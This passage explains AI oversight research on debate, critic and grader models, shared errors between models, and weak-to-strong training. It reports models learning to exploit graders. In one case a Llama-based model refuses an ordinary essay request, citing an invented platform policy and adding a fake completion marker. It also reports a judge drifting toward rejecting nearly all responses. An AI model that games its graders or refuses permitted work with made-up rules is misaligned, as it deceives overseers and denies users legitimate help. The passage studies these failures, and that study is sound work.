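If a private individual's birthday never appeared in the training data, one debater can argue for 3 July and the other for 15 June. Both can invent supporting details, and neither can refute the other's. Because neither debater knows the date, the transcript contains no information about it, so more rounds can make the judge more confident but not more accurate. The debaters would need an outside source, such as an official record that the judge can verify.

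Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that admission. Their example is a board game that may last too long for a debate of 100 moves to settle. Alice can say that the game is too long, and the two then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim was false. In the birthday example, Bob could defeat a claim of ignorance by producing a record of the date.

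It is hard to decide when the judge should accept a debater's claim of ignorance. If the judge accepts it too readily, debaters will claim ignorance about everything, which developers would notice. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out. Prover-estimator debate offers a partial safeguard, because a prover that can't support its arguments will have an average payoff below a known level. Developers can then tell that training has failed, though they still won't have the missing answer.

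Sometimes neither debater knows the answer at the start, but it follows from what they know. Trying to refute each other may then lead one of them to work it out, if they can do the necessary computation. A false belief that both hold is more dangerous, and copies of one model are likely to share such beliefs. Neither debater will challenge the false claim, and the judge will take their silence as a reason to believe it.

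## AI critics and graders that are given more time

A critic is a model that looks for faults in work and describes them to the overseer. Critique is simpler than debate because the critic doesn't have to defend its own answer. A grader, or AI judge, gives the verdict itself, as a score or a choice between two answers. Both can use extra computation by reasoning for longer or reviewing the same work several times.

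### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

Suppose a model has put 100 words in alphabetical order and made one mistake. An overseer working alone may have to compare all 99 neighbouring pairs to find it. If a critic names the two words that are in the wrong order, the overseer needs only one comparison, which also shows whether the critic is right. The critic has done a search that the overseer had no time to do, using only information already in the list.

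The critic helps the overseer much less when it finds no mistakes, because the overseer still has to make 99 comparisons to confirm that the list has none. A critic can therefore give strong evidence that work is bad but only weak evidence that it is good.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested critics on tasks like this one and on summaries of a single aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People looked for as many faults as they could in each summary, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

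Some of those extra faults might have been false claims that people accepted too easily. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers judged 73% of the unaided reviewers' criticisms valid and 71% of the aided reviewers', so help hardly changed the proportion of false claims.

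Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The gap matters for oversight because an overseer can check a specific fault that a model points out, but has to trust the model if it says only that the answer is poor.

### A critic for computer code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug, so they knew what a good review should mention. CriticGPT found many more of these bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the mistakes were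 ChatGPT's own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT used extra computation to write its critiques. A search produced 28 candidates for each piece of code and chose one using a score that the researchers could adjust to favour longer or shorter critiques. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. When people edited the critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They removed the model's comments more often than they added their own, which suggests that much of their work was checking what it had found.

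CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people checked the answer again with the critique in front of them, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got such a low rating. The two figures don't directly measure how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

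### Where longer reasoning improves a grader

More recent experiments measure how much graders gain from reasoning. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three sizes of the open model Qwen3 choose the better of two answers, with reasoning mode off and then on. With it off, the models gave only a short explanation before the verdict.

| Grader | Accuracy with a short explanation | Accuracy with long reasoning | Cost of long reasoning |
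|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 times as many tokens |
| 4 billion weights | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6 times as many |
| 8 billion weights | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6 times as many |

Most of the improvement came from mathematics and programming. On questions about knowledge or safety, longer reasoning helped little and sometimes made the graders worse.

One mathematics problem required counting the factors of 7 in 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 50. Seven of these numbers are multiples of 7, and 49, which is 7 × 7, contributes an extra factor, so the answer is 8. When the grader wrote only a short explanation, it preferred a more detailed solution that had miscounted the factors in 49. When it reasoned at length, it counted the factors itself and chose the right solution. But on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the grader chose correctly after a short explanation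 and wrongly after a long one. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures like this to irrelevant considerations that arise in longer reasoning.

These results fit the distinction between compute-limited and information-limited questions, since a grader can redo a sum but can't work out a medical fact it lacks. The graders were also poor at judging when reasoning would help. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether they needed to reason, the answer was yes more than 99% of the time.

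Reasoning can be a better use of computation than generating more answers. In *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), graders that reasoned and chose among 8 answers did at least as well as graders that chose among 64 without reasoning, and they used less computation overall. Grading each step of a solution separately also worked better than grading all the steps at once. Reasoning can also make verdicts more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), graders became less consistent on both easy and hard comparisons when they had to give a verdict without explaining it.

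### Grading work that has no right answer

Essays and advice have no answer key for checking a grader. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used scores from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of an answer key. They trained smaller graders to predict the score, from 0 to 9, that this reference judge would give. The table shows how closely an 8-billion-weight grader agreed with the reference judge when trained to reason at three lengths. Perfect agreement is 100, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.

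| Average thinking tokens | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|
| 43 | 79.9 |
| 200 | 86.0 |
| 982 | 89.3 |

Each increase in length was roughly fivefold, but the first added about 6 points and the second only about 3.

Liu and colleagues then trained other models to earn high scores from the graders. When the graders didn't reason, the models learned to exploit them, so scores from the graders kept rising while scores from the reference judge fell. Using a larger grader only delayed this. When the graders reasoned at length, scores from the reference judge rose too, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the higher scores were misleading.

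One model, based on Llama 3.1, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, it said that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a fake marker to make its response look finished, then a note praising the refusal and an invented policy to justify it. The reference judge gave such outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. In a public test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's outputs to a standard comparison model's about 90% of the time.

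The graders that reasoned at length had been trained on the reference judge's reasoning, and they seem to have picked up its blind spot along with its skill. When graders reasoned but had not been trained on that reasoning, the models trained against them learned to fool only their own grader, not the reference judge. Agreement scores did little to reveal either problem. A larger grader that didn't reason, but had the reference judge's written criteria for each task, reached an agreement of 89.7, and models still learned to exploit it.

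### Slips that average out and errors that do not

Repeating a review helps only with errors that the reviews don't share. Suppose each review misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If the misses are random slips, such as skipping a line, three independent reviews all miss it only 0.8% of the time, but if the misses come from a false belief that every reviewer holds, three reviews still miss it 20% of the time.

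Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. In the middle row of this table, 10% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, and random slips account for the other half of the misses:

| Cause of the misses | One review | Three reviews | Ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only random slips | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| Half slips, half shared blind spots | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Only shared blind spots | 20% | 20% | 20% |

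In the middle row, three reviews catch almost everything that repeated review can catch, and the next seven add almost nothing. The problem is worse if the work's author shares the reviewers' blind spot, because the author will tend to make the mistakes that the reviewers cannot detect.

More reviews also raise more false alarms. If each review wrongly objects to sound work 10% of the time, three independent reviews raise at least one false objection 27% of the time. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this in mathematics by reviewing each proof several times, then running further checks on every reported flaw. The proof counts as correct only if no objection survives. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. If the further checks rejected nine in ten false alarms, the 27% would fall to about 3%, although they might also reject some real flaws.

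Li and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. In one project, a grader checked whether responses met a list of requirements, such as a word limit. The grader assessed 1,000 responses 16 times each, and only 24% received the same verdict on every requirement every time. Training a model on these verdicts still worked well because the grader's inconsistencies were random and largely cancelled out.

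In another project, the same researchers trained a grader to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, programming and logic. By accident, all the correct examples came from a model that wrote at length and all the incorrect ones from a model that wrote tersely, so the grader learned to judge length and style. Its chain of thought still appeared to assess the mathematics, so neither reading its reasoning nor asking it to reason more would have revealed the fault. The problem disappeared when the researchers rebalanced the examples so that length no longer predicted correctness.

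### How alike models' mistakes are

Measuring shared errors takes some care, because two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If each is right 90% of the time, chance alone makes both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. A standard measure counts only the agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

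If the two models are both right or both wrong on 94% of questions, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities as well as their final choices.

They then had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which do have an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

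Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend in separate data. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the two models have no publicly known connection.

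Both studies used older models, and Goel's similarity tests were all multiple-choice, so their results may not hold for today's models or for longer pieces of work. They also show only a correlation. But if the trend continues, a more capable grader will make fewer random mistakes but be more likely to share the remaining errors of the model it grades. A grader from a different developer should still help, though less than an independent reviewer would.

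### A judge that came to reject nearly everything

A grader's standards can also change if it learns from its own verdicts. Li and colleagues trained a judge to decide whether responses met a user's requirements. In one version, the judge had to work out those requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to check its own against. The researchers repeatedly trained it on its earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer responses after each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the responses had not changed. Its criticisms looked reasonable in every round.

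A small shift in each round can produce this result. Suppose a judge starts by accepting 80% of responses, and each round of training makes it reject a tenth of those it would have accepted before. No single round looks alarming, but after 20 rounds the judge accepts only about 10% of responses.

Li and colleagues say that their inequality predicts this failure. It does predict that the judge couldn't gain information about the right standard, but not which way the standard would move. A judge that ended up accepting everything would have fitted the inequality equally well. The example also comes from unfinished work, and they report no acceptance rates. Still, it shows why longer reasoning may not protect a grader, since even careful reasoning from a distorted standard will lead to distorted verdicts.

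### What keeps a grader accurate

The simplest way to protect against drift is to keep the standard fixed, by using a written list of requirements or a judge that never trains on its own verdicts. Li and colleagues consider a stable standard more important than exactly checkable verdicts. But a fixed standard can be wrong, and in Liu's experiment other models learned to fool the reference judge, which never changed.

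Ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct, can correct the standard a grader uses. *LeanPRM* (2026) used the proof checker Lean to label the steps of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. A small grader trained on these labels beat the same model trained on an older set of labels in four of five tests, three of them by about 9 to 14 percentage points. On olympiad-level problems, it picked correct proofs from several attempts more often than chance, while the grader trained on the older labels barely beat chance.

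Bugs that people insert serve the same function for code. When McAleese and colleagues left them out, raters agreed less often about which critiques were better, and critics trained on those ratings performed much worse. But inserted bugs may differ from the ones models produce naturally, so a critic that is good at finding inserted bugs could still miss many natural ones.

For work with no ground truth, people can check a random sample of a grader's verdicts. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, a sample of 50 will include at least one wrong verdict 99.5% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the same sample will include one about 5% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a grader that drifts towards rejecting everything, but poor at catching rare, serious mistakes. They also depend on people recognising errors. A critic can help by pointing out where to look, as long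 as it doesn't miss the same errors as the grader.

### Weak labels for a strong student

Critics and graders are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong model could instead learn the right behaviour from an overseer whose judgement stayed poor. They trained a small model on a task, used its flawed answers as labels to train a much larger model, and tested whether the larger model became more accurate than the small one.

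A strong model can learn to outperform a weaker supervisor if it already has the right concept and needs only to learn which concept the labels are about. Suppose a supervisor sorts reviews into positive and negative and is right 70% of the time, with random errors. Each label carries about 0.12 bits of information about the right answer. Picking one concept out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a few hundred labels could in principle be enough. The model could then sort reviews far better than its supervisor. But if the supervisor always mistakes sarcasm for praise, the model may learn that mistake as part of the task.

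Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered half of the gap.

With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, typical recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when training reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. But on the task closest to the oversight problem, predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

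When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell with further training as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, that overtraining makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. It also concludes that the student's performance is limited by the supervisor's accuracy and by how well the supervisor's confidence matches that accuracy.

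Later work by Goel and colleagues suggests that the labels do more than draw out stored knowledge. They trained 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly supervised student answered 71.9% correctly. It must have drawn on its own knowledge to answer these. Of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the weakly supervised student answered 42.2% correctly. Goel and colleagues conclude that it had also learned from the supervisor, although some of these successes may be luck because each question had only two possible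 answers. Students gained most when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's, so similarity between models is a disadvantage here too.

Burns and colleagues warn that these experiments may be easier than supervising a model more capable than people. Their strong models were trained on large amounts of human writing that showed how to do the tasks well, whereas knowledge that no person has may be harder to draw out. Future models may also be very good at predicting human mistakes and so more likely to copy them, like the reporter in the vault example that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. The researchers could measure how much of the gap a student had recovered only because they had the correct answers. Without them, an overseer who sees a student's answer that differs from a label can't tell whether the student's answer is correct.
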